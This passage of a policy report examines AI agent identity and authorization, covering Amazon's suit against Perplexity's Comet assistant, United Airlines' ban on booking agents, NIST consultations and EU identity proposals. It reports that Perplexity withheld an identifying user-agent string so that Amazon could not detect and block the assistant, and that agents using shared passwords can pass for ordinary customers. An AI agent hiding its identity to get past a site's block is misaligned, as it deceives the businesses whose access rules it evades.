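Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow the company's AI products in its store. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity chose not to use a distinctive user-agent string, a short text a browser uses to identify itself. Such a string would have let Amazon see when the assistant was active and block it.

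Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of secretly accessing private customer accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop people using an assistant that doesn't look at advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" of a violation of computer-fraud law, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

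On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order and sent the case back to the lower court. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act restricts unauthorised access to computers, so Amazon first had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, had communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and the court concluded on the evidence so far that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

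Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling in its dispute with Perplexity, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision concerns a preliminary order, mainly under one statute, and depends heavily on how Comet works. It doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites or hide what they are. In Lisbon, the sub-agent probably ran on its own firm's servers and contacted the hotel directly, so the same reasoning would give that firm much less protection.

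The ruling links the agent's visit to a person, but Amazon may not want to pursue that person. If the user is the one accessing the store, Amazon may have to enforce its rules against its own customers. Only Perplexity can redesign the assistant, though customers can stop using it.

The dispute also shows an incentive problem that signatures can't solve. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it, which gave Perplexity a good commercial reason not to comply. A cryptographic signature would be harder to forge than a user-agent string, but an agent that expects to be blocked has no more reason to send a signature than to send an honest user-agent string. Operators will identify their agents voluntarily only if websites treat identified agents at least as well as unidentified ones.

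### Airlines choose their agents

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced that it would bar unauthorised personal AI agents from booking its flights, on its own site and through travel agencies. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United justified the ban by saying that travellers who share their login details could expose sensitive information, and that agents might make unwanted purchases or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also said that agents could break federal rules, for example at check-in, when a passenger has to confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

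United could reduce the first risk by offering agents restricted OAuth tokens. A token can't replace a declaration that the rules require a human to make, but an agent could book the flight and leave check-in to the traveller.

United has commercial as well as security reasons to restrict AI agents. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said "I don't want to create another middleman", as quoted in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. JetBlue's president said airlines were partly worried that AI intermediaries would eventually want to be paid, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). A ban on agents is therefore weak evidence that they have behaved badly.

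Other companies differ on which agents they allow. Delta accepts agents on customers' accounts, and Southwest lets customers book through ChatGPT. *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it. An agent's access may depend less on its record than on whether its developer has a deal with the business.

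United's sanction falls on the traveller. According to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, which summarises reports in the travel press, the airline's contract now lets it cancel without notice any reservation managed by an agent, and a traveller's consent doesn't make an agent authorised. United promised to honour bookings made before 11 November.

An airline knows its passengers' names, so it usually has someone to hold responsible. But an agent that logs in with the traveller's password can pass for an ordinary customer, so the ban will probably work best against agents that identify themselves.

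Few people may be affected so far. According to Engadget, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and AI agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides. That is about one in 635,000, though Uber can presumably count only the agents it recognises.

### What practitioners told NIST

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on identifying and authorising agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), drew about 650 emailed responses. Most came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). The centre has released a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST staff also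 drew on the comments and on other conversations with the industry for an August blog post, *Back to the Future*.

The post describes several familiar failures. People commonly share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them, and often leave those keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some organisations run agents for only a short time but don't realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived, so a key may still work after its agent is gone.

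Companies also have trouble keeping a central list of agents when employees run them on their own computers under their own accounts. Vendors now sell products for this. Okta, for example, has announced an integration with Google's agent platform that imports agents into a central directory and lets a company link each one to a human owner, according to Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI*. Such a directory could help a company find and retire its own agents, but the Lisbon hotel would learn nothing from it about an agent from a firm that doesn't use it.

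Like South, NIST found that existing standards can handle many uses inside companies. Consumer agents are harder to handle, partly because businesses have little control over them. The post concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one.

Respondents disagreed about how much needs to change. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that more of them wanted new standards to evolve from existing ones than wanted something revolutionary.

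At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, argued that a password or passkey can't prove that a human approved an action. iProov has released open-source software that ties an approval to a live face. The software could have caught the fourteen nights in Lisbon if the traveller had read the request before approving it.

But people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Forrest said some people already have more than a hundred agents. If a hundred agents each asked for approval three times a day, their owner would get a request about every three minutes for sixteen waking hours. NIST warns that people in this position learn to click "allow" automatically, so the record would show approvals that the owner had not seriously considered. Requiring approval only for expensive or irreversible actions looks more practical.

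### Who answered, and what they sell

Responses to a public consultation come from whoever chooses to write, so 650 of them can't be treated as a random sample of organisations. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, describes the responses as coming "from across industry". SpruceID, which builds digital wallets and credential systems, submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). Khoury and Cerda, two executives of a security company, submitted *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*. Such companies know the technical problems well, but they may profit if NIST recommends the kind of product they make.

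A separate consultation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, drew similar requests. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation were among the respondents that favoured giving agents their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. GoDaddy, which sells internet domains, proposed a naming service for agents based on them. Okta sells identity management products, and the OpenID Foundation, which sells none, publishes standards that companies would use to build them.

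*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the official summary of that second consultation, reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Agreement among competitors is some evidence that a problem is real, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because many companies could describe the same rare failure.

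To measure that, researchers would need to randomly sample organisations, list the agents each deployed over a year, and test whether the credentials of retired agents still worked. Asking security managers whether they have a policy for retiring agents would be easier but much less informative.

NIST's project also started with a narrower problem than the one in Lisbon. The February paper proposed a demonstration in business settings and left out external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) explains. NIST later decided to consider consumer uses too. In October it published ten principles that would give every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and temporary, revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles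 for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

### Public identity schemes in Europe

Estonia has moved to assign digital identities to AI agents to make them traceable and link them to humans, according to a Biometric Update article on identity and governance. Its long experience with digital identity for people should make it a useful place to try this. An Estonian identity would help the Lisbon hotel only if the hotel could check it and Estonia would act on a foreign complaint.

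The Brussels think tank CEPS argues for an EU-wide identity scheme for agents in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026). It says European law assumes that only people and legally constituted organisations take part in digital life. The EU's digital identity rules, for example, provide a trusted way to authenticate a person, but agents now negotiate and exchange data on people's behalf. CEPS argues that rules about agents' conduct are unreliable if nobody can establish which agent acted or under whose authority. It therefore wants cryptographic identities for agents, secure protocols for their dealings with humans, and ways to certify the real-world context of what they do.

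The argument for better evidence is strong, and the Medicare case supports it. It is less clear that agents need their own identity system. A person or company could use an existing digital identity to sign a credential for each agent, which would keep the accountable party identifiable without a second register. CEPS also doesn't set out who would issue or revoke the new identities, who would pay for them, or how a European hotel should treat an agent from a country without them. The Chinese system at least assigns most of these jobs, though it leaves important questions about appeals unanswered.

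An international standard could help with foreign agents. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for humans and agents, backed by 54 governments. The agency's security standards group has increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year, including work on suspending agents. Standards can specify how a business should recognise a suspended agent, but a government or a contract has to require the business to turn it away.
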